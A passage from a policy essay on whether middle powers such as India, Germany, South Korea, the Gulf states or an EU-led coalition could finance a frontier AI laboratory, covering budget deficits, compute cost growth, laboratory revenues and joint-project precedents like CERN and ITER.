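India's current account deficit, the amount by which its payments to the rest of the world exceed its receipts, was about $23 billion in the financial year 2024–25. A research programme that spent $25 billion a year on imported chips or foreign computing would roughly double it. India would have to attract more foreign capital, run down its reserves or let the rupee fall. The rupee's fall since March 2024 has already made the same computing 15% more expensive in rupees. Business Today lists volatile capital flows and higher energy prices among the risks to India's finances, and both tend to weaken the rupee just as imports become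 more expensive.

South Korean companies, by contrast, earn far more dollars than an AI laboratory would need. *Current account surplus in second quarter ranked world No. 2*, an article on the Korean government's website, reports that the country's second-quarter surplus was larger than Germany's and Japan's combined and second only to China's. South Korean companies also make much of the memory used in AI chips, so part of the money spent on chips would return to the country.

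India could reduce the problem by renting from data centres on its own soil, as the IndiaAI Mission does, because engineers, land and power are paid for in rupees. But the owners of those data centres still have to import the chips and will include that cost in their prices.

### What governments have found in emergencies

Those who think middle powers lack will rather than money can point to some very large sums.

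The pandemic is the most dramatic example of how much a state can spend. Canada's governments had a balanced budget in 2019 and a deficit of 10.9% of GDP in 2020. At today's GDP, that deficit would be about $270 billion, enough to pay for eleven years of research compute. By 2022 Canada was back in surplus. Britain's deficit rose from 2.4% of GDP in 2019 to 12.9% in 2020, and its finances have not fully recovered.

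EU governments set aside about €650 billion ($740 billion) between September 2021 and early 2023 to protect households and companies from high energy prices, according to Bruegel. Germany alone announced a "protective shield" of €200 billion ($228 billion) in autumn 2022. It spent well under half of that because gas prices fell, but within weeks of the announcement parliament had approved borrowing equal to nine years of research compute.

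Germany's special funds are a closer parallel, since they pay for equipment and construction over several years. In 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, Germany changed its constitution so that it could borrow €100 billion ($114 billion) for its armed forces, which comes to $23 billion a year over five years. In March 2025 it changed the constitution again to exempt defence spending above 1% of GDP from its borrowing limit and to allow a €500 billion fund for railways, bridges, hospitals and other infrastructure. Over twelve years, the fund will provide about $47 billion a year, as much as a leading laboratory spends on all its computing.

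The infrastructure fund could pay for some AI, because its purposes include research and digital projects. A one-gigawatt data centre would cost about €33 billion, or 7% of the fund. The fund is less suited to covering yearly rent and salaries, because it is meant for investment. States, cities and ministries have claimed most of the money, and the IMF assumes in its forecasts that Germany will use up most of the fiscal room it created in 2025.

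These precedents show that rich states can borrow enough to fund a laboratory, but they are weaker evidence that a state would choose to.

An emergency ends. Suppose a government borrows $100 billion once, at 4% interest. It can pay $4 billion a year in interest indefinitely, while the economy grows and the debt shrinks in comparison. A laboratory needs money every year. If the government borrows $25 billion a year for ten years at the same rate, and borrows the interest too, it will owe

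$$25 \times \frac{1.04^{10}-1}{0.04} \approx 300\ \text{billion dollars.}$$

Interest on that debt would cost $12 billion a year, and the laboratory would still need another $25 billion a year to operate. This assumes its annual costs never grow.

Emergency spending also reaches almost everyone. Every German household with a gas boiler gained from the price cap, and voters could see the saving on their bills. A frontier laboratory would pay about a thousand specialists and the owners of many chips, most of them abroad. Any wider benefits would come later and be spread thinly. An energy subsidy is also certain to lower bills, while a laboratory could spend $25 billion and produce a model that nobody prefers to an American one.

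Germany's constitution lets the government exceed its borrowing limit in an emergency beyond its control. In November 2023 the constitutional court stopped the government from moving €60 billion of unused pandemic borrowing into a climate and industry fund, which was also supposed to subsidise chip factories. If a government borrowed more by calling the AI race an emergency, it could expect a challenge in the same court. A long American cut-off would give it a stronger legal case than the short one of June 2026.

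Defence spending complicates this picture, because it recurs every year and many governments have still agreed to raise it. Governments can take on recurring costs when voters are frightened enough. But it took a large war in Europe to secure those increases, and European governments had spent the previous eight years missing a target of only 2% of GDP.

### A laboratory as an asset

Supporters of public investment have a good reply to some of this. A laboratory leaves the state with something it can sell, whereas an energy subsidy is gone once households have burned the gas. They therefore compare funding a laboratory to buying shares in a company, and count only the expected loss as a true cost to the taxpayer.

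Under EU accounting rules, if a government buys shares on terms that a private investor would accept, the purchase doesn't count towards its deficit, although any borrowing behind it still adds to gross debt. If the government has no realistic prospect of a return, statisticians treat the payment as a subsidy and count it in full. France could therefore put several billion euros into Mistral alongside private investors without breaking its promises on the deficit, but spending the same amount on a public laboratory that gave its models away would break them.

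How much of the money the state could recover depends on what it bought. If it rented computing, it would have no equipment afterwards, only a model, which loses most of its value when a better one comes out, and a team whose members can resign. A state that built its own data centre would keep more. At the American sites that Epoch AI tracks, about a third of the cost goes to buildings, power and other things besides computing hardware. Much of that keeps its value after the first chips are obsolete, and a grid connection may even become more valuable.

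Mistral's valuation of $24 billion gives some idea of what a middle-power laboratory might be worth. That is roughly the cost of one year of research compute. Mistral reached this value on far less money, so its founders and early investors have made large gains. But a state that spent $25 billion a year for three years and ended up with a laboratory worth the same amount would have lost about two-thirds of its investment.

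Before committing, a government can test the argument by asking private investors to put up half the money on the same terms. If they agree, the state's share of a $25 billion bill falls to $12.5 billion, which is 0.5% of GDP for Canada and less for every other country in the table except South Korea. If they refuse, the laboratory probably has little resale value, and the state would be paying for security or prestige, which may be worth the money but should be budgeted as a cost.

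### The Gulf states and Norway

A few small, rich states could pay for a frontier laboratory without taxing or borrowing, using a year's returns from their sovereign wealth funds, which invest public savings mostly from oil and gas. The fund sizes and AI deals below date from the end of 2024 to early 2026. Abu Dhabi and Kuwait do not publish full totals, so we use outside estimates where figures are missing. The budget balances are the IMF's forecasts from April.

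| State | Budget balance, 2026 ($bn) | Main funds |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | +66 | About $2.1 trillion |
| Kuwait | +41 | About $1 trillion |
| United Arab Emirates | +32 | About $1.1 trillion in the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority; $330 billion in Mubadala |
| Saudi Arabia | –47 | $913 billion in the Public Investment Fund |

The IMF compiled its forecasts by 1 April, soon after the Middle East war began, so the Gulf figures are especially uncertain. Kuwait's budget would be slightly in deficit without investment income, but the IMF puts that income at nearly 29% of GDP, or $42 billion a year. That is about the price of all the computing at a leading laboratory, even though Kuwait's economy is one-fifteenth the size of South Korea's.

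Norway could spend $25 billion a year, only 1.2% of its fund, but its own rules make this very hard. The fund may invest only outside Norway, and governments aim to withdraw no more than about 3% of its value a year, roughly $63 billion. Those withdrawals already pay for a large part of the ordinary budget. The fund holds shares in Nvidia, Microsoft and other American companies, so Norwegians profit from the AI boom without directing it.

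Saudi Arabia has the most visible national AI company, but its government also has the tightest budget. The Public Investment Fund owns the company, Humain, which the government launched in May 2025 to build data centres, develop Arabic models and invest in other companies. The fund has $913 billion in assets, but much of that consists of stakes in Saudi companies and unfinished building projects, which it cannot sell quickly.

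Humain has announced plans for 1.9 gigawatts of data centres by 2030 and about 6 gigawatts by 2034. At $38 billion a gigawatt, the first target would cost $72 billion and the second $228 billion. It has agreed on a $10 billion programme with the chip designer AMD and plans a 500-megawatt site for xAI to use. It has also invested $3 billion in xAI, three times the price of a final training run. In November 2025 the American government allowed Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. These have about the computing power of 87,500 H100s and could finish the example run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations in a little over six months, if Humain used them for nothing else. Its own best-known model, ALLaM, has 34 billion parameters and mainly serves Arabic speakers.

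Abu Dhabi has gone further in the same direction. MGX, an investment company that Mubadala and the Emirati AI group G42 founded in 2024, could eventually manage more than $100 billion. It has bought stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and is an original funder of OpenAI's Stargate project in America. It joined BlackRock, Microsoft, Nvidia and others in agreeing to buy the American data-centre company Aligned for about $40 billion. It is also the main foreign investor in the planned campus near Paris.

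The Emirates are building at home too. G42 is developing a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, but OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the first gigawatt. Domestic model-building has been far smaller. Falcon 180B, which a government research institute in Abu Dhabi released in 2023, has 180 billion parameters and learned from 3.5 trillion tokens:

$$6 \times (1.8 \times 10^{11}) \times (3.5 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{24}\ \text{operations.}$$

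That is less than 1% of the frontier example. Later Emirati models have mostly been smaller and cheaper to run.

Most of the Gulf's AI money has gone into stakes in American companies and data centres that American companies will use. This makes sense for a fund manager, because investing in a leading laboratory is less risky than starting a competitor with few experienced researchers. The stakes may also have helped the Gulf states get export licences for chips. But a minority shareholder has no right to a copy of the company's models. When Anthropic switched off its two most advanced models in June 2026, Abu Dhabi lost access to them even though its investment fund MGX owned a stake in the company.

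## Whether a state could keep paying as costs grow

For a state that wants to train models repeatedly, how fast the cost grows matters more than how high it starts. A year of research compute costs about 1% of German government revenue. If the cost tripled every year while revenue grew by 5%, Germany would pay almost 3% of revenue in the second year and 8% in the third, which is two and a half times its 2024 defence budget. If the cost grew by 50% a year instead, the share in the third year would be 2%.

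### How fast the bill is growing

In November 2026 Josh You (2026), in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, published Epoch AI's estimate that compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and was spending at a rate of close to $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. About 3.1 years separate the middle of 2023 from the middle of that quarter, so the two endpoints give a yearly growth factor of

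$$\left(\frac{39.6}{0.433}\right)^{1/3.1} \approx 4.3.$$

The third quarter included a lot of expensive short-term computing, which could exaggerate the trend, but the full-year figures show much the same growth, from $6.8 billion in 2025 to an estimated $29 billion in 2026. OpenAI's spending is expected to roughly triple, from $16 billion in 2025 to $50 billion in 2026.

A state's costs would probably grow more slowly than either figure suggests. Anthropic was catching up, since its cloud bill was a little over 40% of OpenAI's in both 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI. Both totals also include inference, which grows with the number of customers. OpenAI's research compute cost about $5 billion in 2024 and will cost $25–32 billion in 2026. That is growth of 2.2 to 2.5 times a year, close to the 2.4 times a year that Epoch AI once estimated for the largest final training runs. Anthropic's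 research bill is growing much faster, from $4.1 billion in 2025 to about $19 billion in 2026.

The companies' own plans point to slower growth. In August, OpenAI expected to spend about $750 billion on computing by 2030, according to reporting by The Information relayed in *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI* (龙, 2026). If that total covers 2026 to 2030 and spending starts at $50 billion a year, annual spending grows about 1.6-fold each year and reaches $300 billion in 2030. If the period ends in 2029, annual spending doubles each year. OpenAI also forecast a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts of capacity for 2027 and plans to have 30 by 2030. If the 2027 figure is 12, capacity would grow by only about 36% a year from then to 2030.

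Anthropic's contracts suggest a similar pace. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts the company's total commitments at $900.9 billion and says it expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030. To reach that amount, its spending would have to grow about 1.6-fold a year. But signed contracts are a minimum, and both companies keep raising their plans. OpenAI's earlier forecast was $665 billion. In December 2025 Anthropic told investors it would spend $180 billion on rented servers by 2029, and nine months later it had signed deals worth up to $517 billion over about a decade.

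### What growth does to a budget

Suppose a programme takes 0.5% of government revenue in its first year. That is about $8.5 billion in Britain, roughly what a follower would need for a $1 billion final run and the research behind it if its spending were divided like Z.ai's. If costs multiply by *g* each year and revenue grows by 5%, the share after *t* years is

$$0.5\% \times \left(\frac{g}{1.05}\right)^{t}.$$

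| Yearly cost growth | Comparable to | After 1 year | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | Anthropic since 2023 | 1.9% | 7.3% | 28% | 105% |
| 3-fold | OpenAI | 1.4% | 4.1% | 12% | 33% |
| 2.4-fold | OpenAI's research compute | 1.1% | 2.6% | 6.0% | 14% |
| 2-fold | OpenAI's plan, if it ends in 2029 | 1.0% | 1.8% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| 1.5-fold | Slightly below OpenAI's plan, if it ends in 2030 | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.5% | 2.1% |

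A cheaper start doesn't help for long. If costs triple every year, halving the first bill delays the point at which the programme reaches any given share of revenue by only eight months. Cutting the first bill to a tenth delays it by a little over two years. Faster economic growth helps even less. If revenue grew by 10% a year, as it might in a fast-growing economy with some inflation, the programme would still take 28% of it after four years.

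Even the bottom row is demanding for a state that wants a leading laboratory's research budget. Germany's $25 billion bill would grow to about $127 billion after four years, or 4% of revenue, well above what the country spent on defence in 2024. A finance ministry could plan for that, but it would be one of the largest items in the budget. The follower's programme would cost Britain about $43 billion a year, or 2.1% of revenue.

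### How long fast growth can last

If its cost tripled every year for four years, the British programme would cost almost $700 billion, nearly as much as the four hyperscalers' capital expenditure for 2026. Growth in laboratories' spending should slow for several reasons long before a follower's costs get that large.

Chip production is one limit on how fast training costs can grow. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 the rate was roughly sixfold, according to Epoch AI. Growth may be slowing further, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Other suppliers are still speeding up. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power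 of the Google TPUs shipped by Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

OpenAI and Anthropic can grow faster than the industry only until they use most of its chips. Epoch AI calculates that worldwide AI capex would then have to more than double every year to sustain fourfold growth, even after allowing for better chips. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, capex would exceed $8 trillion in 2030, or almost 8% of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

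Hyperscalers' capex has been growing by about 70% a year. If laboratories' costs slowed to that rate, the programme that starts at 0.5% of revenue would take 3.4% after four years. If costs triple for two more years before slowing to 70% growth, the share reaches 11%. So a state can't rely on the eventual slowdown, because two more years of tripling costs are enough to make the programme unaffordable.

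Money could run short before chips do. In June Epoch AI reported that the combined cash capex of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Capex exceeded operating cash flow at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta that quarter. Companies in that position can keep expanding, but they have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings.

Lenders have so far been willing to fund frontier computing, and Epoch AI concluded in its August case study of Anthropic that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. Its main evidence is the nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's chips and data centres. Investors agreed to lend much of it before Anthropic's revenue took off in 2026. They lent against five data centres that had not been built, because the company renting the sites had signed long leases and Google had agreed to cover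 part of the losses if that company stopped paying. The debt for one of these sites, Lake Mariner, still carries 7.75% interest, so lenders see real risk.

The deals have grown since then. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) describes a lease announced in October that is nearly twice the size of the $34.5 billion one in Epoch AI's study. Broadcom has again promised to absorb losses if Anthropic defaults.

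The Information argues instead that capital is becoming the main bottleneck. It cites a McKinsey projection that demand for data centres could reach 156 gigawatts by 2030, which would take nearly $7 trillion of investment. It also spoke to executives from CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda, smaller cloud companies that borrow on worse terms than Google or Microsoft. The two views are compatible, because a leading laboratory with rich suppliers can finance its next data centre even if the whole industry may struggle to finance everything it wants by 2030. Epoch AI's study also covers a period when Anthropic's revenue was rising very fast, and lenders could become more cautious if that growth stopped.

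If finance became scarce, spending by the leading AI companies would grow more slowly, and the price of renting chips would probably fall. A government with good credit could then catch up while private companies were cutting back. But it would have to start spending just as the industry's troubles made the investment look foolish.

### The same ability gets cheaper

Frontier training is getting more expensive because laboratories are buying much more computing, not because each unit costs more. AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. At that rate, the hypothetical run of 10²⁶ operations that now costs $225 million would cost about $79 million in four years, even if training methods did not improve. This year, however, rental prices have risen.

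Running models is getting cheaper too. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for agentic inference, in which a model carries out long tasks on its own, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing could therefore do nearly 1.8 times as much of this work. Even after this year's 30% rise in the price of a chip-hour, the same work would cost about a quarter less. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) points out that total spending still rises because usage grows faster than costs fall. A ministry's bill could rise for the same reason if it gave every official an AI agent.

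A state that only wants a fixed level of ability may not need to pay for training at all. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that since January the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by about four months. In cybersecurity, the gap was six to seven months in October. These figures support the view that a laboratory's budget is the wrong yardstick. They also weaken the case for building a national model a year or two behind the frontier, unless the state needs to control how it is made. Such control mattered to South Korea's judges, who rejected a model containing a component from Alibaba. The supply of open models also depends on companies, many of them Chinese, that could stop releasing them.

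A state that wants to stay close to the frontier benefits much less from cheaper chips, because the leaders buy the same chips. Suppose its AI budget is a fixed share of revenue and grows 5% a year. With chips improving by 30% a year, its computing power grows by a factor of 1.05 × 1.3, or about 1.37. If the leaders' research spending keeps growing 2.4-fold a year, their computing power grows 3.1-fold. The state then takes more than three and a half years to match one year of the leaders' growth, so it falls almost nine months further behind every year. If the leaders' spending grows only 1.5-fold, the state still falls more than six months further behind each year. These estimates cover only computing power, and a state that copies the leaders' methods could lag less in ability.

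### Customers and taxpayers

Anthropic's computing bill has grown faster than most costs in the budget table, but the company can pay it because its sales have grown even faster.

| Period | Revenue ($bn) | Compute and infrastructure ($bn) | Compute as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.5 | 6.8 | 151% |
| First half of 2026 | 16.3 | 8.9 | 55% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 17.0 | 9.9 | 58% |

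The 2025 figures come from press reports and company projections, and the later ones from Anthropic's filings. In 2025, investors paid part of Anthropic's computing bill. In the first half of 2026, revenue from customers covered the whole bill and left $7.3 billion for everything else.

A successful laboratory can therefore bear cost growth that a finance ministry could not, because its revenue grows too. If costs and revenue both quadruple, costs take up the same share of revenue as before. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue tripled from $13 billion to more than $40 billion over the year to August 2026. No government's tax revenue grows that fast. A state laboratory without customers has to ask parliament for every increase, and each request is larger than the last.

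Anthropic's financial position is weaker than it looks from the table. Anthropic spent 48% of its revenue on computing in the second quarter, and 58% after it rented a lot of short-term capacity. Dina relays TechCrunch's view that the increase is probably temporary, since Anthropic plans to replace that capacity with cheaper long-term supply. But according to Rijo, the increase turned an operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million.

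*Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports a far larger net loss of $23.3 billion for the same quarter and attributes it mainly to computing. Computing can't be the main cause, because the total computing bill was $9.9 billion and the operating loss already includes it. Nearly all of the net loss must come from items outside the company's operations.

OpenAI's revenue doesn't yet cover its computing costs. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*, put its third-quarter revenue at about $10 billion, while its computing, at $50 billion a year, costs an average of $12.5 billion a quarter. Investors are paying the difference, along with salaries and other expenses.

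Income from customers can also disappear. Anthropic warns in its filing that most of its revenue depends on usage and much of it isn't under long-term contract, while the company must pay for its computing regardless. Its finance chief, Krishna Rao, said in an interview quoted by 24/7 Wall St. (2026) that small changes in monthly or weekly growth compound into "very, very different outcomes". Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth fell from 147% in the second quarter to 45% in the third. Azhar (2026), in *Madness and mayhem*, doesn't see this as a stall, because 45% a quarter is about the pace of the whole AI market and would still more than quadruple revenue in a year.

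Tax revenue is much steadier than a private laboratory's income, so a public laboratory would be more likely to survive a year in which demand collapsed, provided that parliament kept funding it. It would also gain much less than a private one if demand rose sharply.

### What a state could earn back

A state laboratory could also seek customers to help cover its costs. Less than a third of Anthropic's computing spending in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers, or at most 18 cents per dollar of revenue. A laboratory with the same margin would need about $31 billion in annual sales to pay for $25 billion of research compute, not counting salaries.

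Few companies could sell that much. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. The two American companies had combined annualised revenue of roughly $105 billion in August, so the six Chinese firms would average less than $2 billion each, despite having a huge home market and building some of the best models outside America. A European or Korean laboratory might charge more than they do, especially to customers who distrust both superpowers, but it would have to sell many times as much to fund frontier research. If it gave its models away, as many public projects intend to, selling access would be even harder.

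A government can also buy from its own laboratory. If it has five million public employees and spends $500 a year on AI for each of them, the laboratory receives $2.5 billion, a tenth of the cost of a year's research compute. Taxpayers still provide that money, so the government saves only what it would otherwise have paid foreign suppliers, minus the cost of using a weaker product if the national model is worse. One advantage of guaranteed orders over a grant is that the laboratory can borrow against them.

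A state that owns its data centre can rent out the machines, as xAI does. xAI's contract with Anthropic runs until May 2029, but either side can cancel with 90 days' notice, and xAI cannot train its own models on the chips Anthropic uses. A state could rent to others between its own large training runs, but it would be exposed to the same price swings as any cloud company.

Buying shares does the most to keep the state's spending from rising with the laboratory's costs. Suppose a government pays $5 billion for half of a new laboratory, which makes the company worth $10 billion. The laboratory's models sell well, and two years later private investors value it at $30 billion and put in $30 billion on top of that. The government has paid nothing more and its stake is worth $15 billion, but it now owns a quarter of the company instead of half. After another round of the same kind, it would own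 an eighth. It could insist on a special share with a veto over moving the company or its models abroad, though investors would then pay less for the other shares. If the models sold badly, private investors would not put money in, and the government would have to choose between paying the next, larger bill alone and closing the laboratory.

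## Whether a group of states could pay together

The EU, Canada and Australia could fund a $500 billion frontier laboratory if each paid a little under 0.5% of its GDP a year for four years. That is about what governments have spent on average to hold down oil prices. The $500 billion estimate comes from Leicht's *The Moonshot* (June 2026), the most detailed public costing of a joint laboratory. No group of states has ever put that much money into one organisation, and Leicht doesn't expect one to do so now.

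Sharing makes economic sense because a model costs the same to train however many countries use it. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, compares training to writing a book and inference to printing copies. Each new member lowers the others' share of the training cost, but every country still pays for its own inference.

### What the $500 billion would buy

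Leicht wants the coalition to copy the American laboratories as closely as it can, because their method is the only one known to produce a frontier model. A company free to make its own technical decisions would hire the American laboratories' researchers, absorb the best teams from firms such as Mistral and Cohere, and buy about as much computing power as one major American laboratory had on order.

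| Item | Cost over four years ($bn) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| About 3 million chips, in data centres drawing 5–6 gigawatts | 275–300 | Market prices plus a guessed premium |
| Holding political support | 80 | Guess |
| Staff | 65 | Reported pay for top researchers; guesses for the rest |
| Buying existing AI firms | 25 | Company valuations; a guess at how much of the sector to buy |
| Renting computing until the data centres open | 25 | Market prices; a guess at the amount |
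| Energy and grids | 13 | Guess |
| Access to foreign AI agents | 3 | Guess |
| Total | 486–511 | |

About two-thirds of the total is for chips, acquisitions and rented computing, and those estimates start from market prices. The other $161 billion is mostly guesswork. Leicht says he is no expert on chips or data centres and that his numbers could be off by a lot.

His figure for chips works out at $92,000–100,000 per installed chip, or roughly $52 billion per gigawatt. Independent prices are lower. Epoch AI's figure for real American sites is about $30 billion per gigawatt of whole-facility power, which would put 5–6 gigawatts at $150–180 billion. Juijn, Pataki and colleagues' *CERN for AI*, a plan for a European laboratory, budgets about €61,000 ($70,000) per installed chip in 2024 prices, so 3 million would cost $210 billion. Mistral borrowed $830 million this year to buy 13,800 chips,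 or $60,000 each. If the loan covered only hardware, and buildings and power add as much as they do in America, 3 million chips would cost about $265 billion.

Leicht attributes his higher price to the coalition's inexperience and competition for chips. The explanation is reasonable in a year of rising component prices. At Juijn and colleagues' price, the whole project would cost about $420 billion.

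The number of chips is a bigger worry than their price. Three million of them equal about 7 million H100s, more than the five leading developers together were using at the end of 2025. But the coalition would finish installing them around 2030, when OpenAI plans to have 30 gigawatts, and the joint laboratory would have less than a fifth of that. Because the laboratory would serve few customers at first, it is fairer to compare it with OpenAI's research computing. If OpenAI still used half its capacity for research, the laboratory would have a little over a third as much computing as OpenAI's researchers.

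Leicht's staff budget includes $10 billion for 150 senior researchers at $5–8 million a year each, but four years of that pay comes to only $3–5 billion. The error is small compared with the $40 billion he budgets for another 3,000 employees, an average of $3.3 million each a year. Juijn and colleagues assume the same headcount at €500,000 ($570,000) each a year. Leicht allows more because the project has no shares to offer and he wants to hire people from the leading laboratories who know their unpublished methods. He sets aside at least another $10 billion to replace the shares they would forfeit by leaving.

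Some of the smaller items already look too low. The $25 billion for acquisitions was meant to buy roughly half the AI sector in the member countries, but by September investors valued Mistral alone at $24 billion. The energy item includes $3 billion for running costs, which would cover about one year of operation at full size, given the electricity price Epoch AI assumes. The $25 billion for rented computing is more generous, equal to 20 months of what Anthropic pays xAI.

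The $80 billion for political support would fund cheaper electricity for industry, payments to regions that host data centres, and compensation for people who lose out. Such support has no market price. Leicht calls these measures "a package of bribes", though he adds that some governments have been considering such spending anyway.

### Dividing the bill

The next table divides $125 billion a year in proportion to GDP. The GDP figures are the 2026 IMF estimates used in the comparison of seven countries' finances, plus rounded assumptions of $22.5 trillion for the EU and $2 trillion for Australia.

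| Member | EU, Canada and Australia ($bn a year) | With the UK, Japan and South Korea ($bn a year) |
|---|---|---|
| EU | 104 | 74 |
| – Germany's part | 25 | 18 |
| – France's part | 16 | 12 |
| Canada | 12 | 8 |
| Australia | 9 | 7 |
| United Kingdom | – | 14 |
| Japan | – | 14 |
| South Korea | – | 7 |
| Share of each member's GDP | 0.46% | 0.33% |

Germany's contribution to the smaller coalition, $25 billion a year, would be enough at today's prices to rent as much compute as a leading laboratory uses for research in a year. Joining would not save Germany money, but it would give Germany a share in a much larger programme that also owns its data centres. Canada would gain more, because its $12 billion a year would buy nothing comparable alone.

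The EU's $104 billion is about half of its annual budget. Member states could each pay their part, or the EU could borrow for all of them. *Middle power AI agency* (2026), from the American think tank Brookings, suggests borrowing through a "European Strategic AI Bond" and considers the obstacles political and legal rather than financial. Every member must consent to the EU's long-term budget and to any new source of revenue. The EU also begins repaying its pandemic borrowing in 2028, and opponents would probably challenge new borrowing in court.

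Negotiating for longer also raises the price. Leicht told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, that a six-month delay would add at least $100 billion, because chips would be scarcer and the American laboratories further ahead. He gave that estimate in the weeks after the June cut-off, so by his reckoning the price is now about $600 billion. That would be 0.56% of GDP a year for the smaller coalition and 0.40% for the larger one. He expects that by the time governments agreed to $600 billion, the project would need $1 trillion.

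### What states have paid for together

Advocates of joint AI projects usually point to CERN, the aircraft maker Airbus and ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France. All three have lasted for decades at a tiny fraction of this cost. The table converts Swiss francs at $1.25 each, and its figures for past projects are rounded and not adjusted for inflation.

| Joint project | Public money | Period | Average per year ($bn) |
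|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | About CHF 1.4 billion a year | Continuing | 1.8 |
| ITER | Roughly €20–25 billion | 2007–2034 | 0.9 |
| Airbus | About $15 billion in government loans | 1969–2006 | 0.4 |
| The EU's pandemic recovery fund | Up to about €800 billion | 2021–2026 | 150 |
| Leicht's laboratory | $500 billion | Four years | 125 |

CERN's member states pay in proportion to national income under a treaty, so they don't have to negotiate their shares every year. CERN pays for big machines by spreading the cost over many years. It estimates that its next collider will cost around 15 billion Swiss francs ($19 billion) and expects most of the money to come from its regular budget, but the joint AI laboratory would cost as much as the collider every eight weeks.

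ITER, the international fusion reactor project, shows the risk of *juste retour* ("fair return"), the demand that each state's money go to its own companies. Members contribute mostly parts instead of cash. Factories in Europe and South Korea made sections of the same vacuum vessel, and engineers had to repair edges that didn't match. In 2006 the members expected to pay about €5 billion and start the reactor in 2016. The current plan has research starting in 2034, 18 years later. Such a delay would do more harm to an AI project, because a model that arrived even two years late would be obsolete.

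Airbus is the best commercial precedent. Governments lent it money to develop new aircraft, and it repaid them as the planes sold. A 1992 agreement with the United States capped such loans at a third of an aircraft's development cost, so the company had to find the rest. The American government put the loans at $15 billion in a later trade dispute. Airbus delivered its first plane in 1974 and did not overtake Boeing in annual deliveries until 2003. It could wait that long because a good aircraft sells for decades.

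The pandemic recovery fund is the only case of states borrowing together on the scale that a frontier laboratory requires. It gave nearly all the money to national governments for their own plans, so every finance minister could point to projects at home. A joint laboratory would instead spend most of its money at a few sites, and more than half of that would go to chip and equipment suppliers, mainly Nvidia.

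### Keeping the members together

The United States could break up a coalition by offering one member a better deal. Leicht imagines it promising Britain large data-centre investments and an exemption from export controls. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would join at the start, because all three still expect more from their own relations with Washington. His first coalition therefore consists of the EU, Canada and Australia.

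Existing commitments add to the pressure. The EU, Japan and South Korea have all joined Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on AI supply chains. According to Brookings, Reuters obtained a draft letter in August in which the State Department tells governments that they cannot combine membership with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters could not establish whether Washington would send the letter. Its immediate target is a Chinese-led organisation, but the wording could also cover a joint laboratory.

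To guard against defection, Leicht proposes collecting all the money on the first day and refunding none of it. A member that left would lose its stake in the company. Defection matters because it shifts the burden to the remaining members, whose share would rise from 0.46% to 0.58% of GDP if Germany dropped out of the smaller coalition. A treaty promise to pay later would offer less protection. The United States had already signed the ITER agreement when Congress cut the country's 2008 contribution from the $160 million requested to less than $11 million. Paying everything in advance avoids that risk, but borrowing $500 billion at once at 4% interest would cost $20 billion in the first year, less whatever the unspent money earned.

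*The Future's Not Set*, guywj's reply to the essay, proposes a cheaper way to test the members' loyalty. The same countries would first pool their strong positions in the chip supply chain and bargain together for access to American models. Staying united would either save them $500 billion or build the alliance that a laboratory needs, and if they fell apart, they would find out before spending that money. This is a sensible first step, but it takes time, and the price Leicht gives rises with every month of waiting.

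*Juste retour* would do less damage here than at ITER. Dividing 5.5 gigawatts among five countries would give each 1.1 gigawatts, enough to finish the example run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations in under three weeks if all the chips worked on it. Identical data centres also don't have to fit together like parts of a reactor. Juijn and colleagues accept up to five sites but warn against giving every member one, because training slows when distant chips have to exchange data. Leicht would also spread the company's offices over several cities, to share the tax revenue and to suit the researchers.

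Members would still argue about the price of joining. In November 2025, talks on British access to the EU's €150 billion defence loan programme broke down over how much Britain should pay. Canada reached an agreement days later, which fits Leicht's guess about who would join first.

He would keep governments out of the laboratory's technical work to speed up decisions. Each member would appoint a senior politician, a "czar", with a small expert staff. The czars would tell the company which political limits it must respect, and warn their own governments when those governments were getting in its way. Brookings prefers formal votes, with a supermajority for large spending decisions so that no single member can block them. It would also leave technical choices to specialists.

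Neither arrangement shortens the negotiations needed to set up the company. The EU announced its gigafactories in February 2025 and had not signed a contract for one by early December 2026. Leicht hopes for a frontier model within about two years of the company's launch, so a delay of that length before launch would roughly double the total time.

### When money cannot buy chips

Three million chips would be a large but feasible order, equal to about a third of all the AI computing power that manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025. Production is growing fast, and a coalition that paid enough could probably outbid other customers. But it could not buy the chips at any price if an American export ban blocked the sale.

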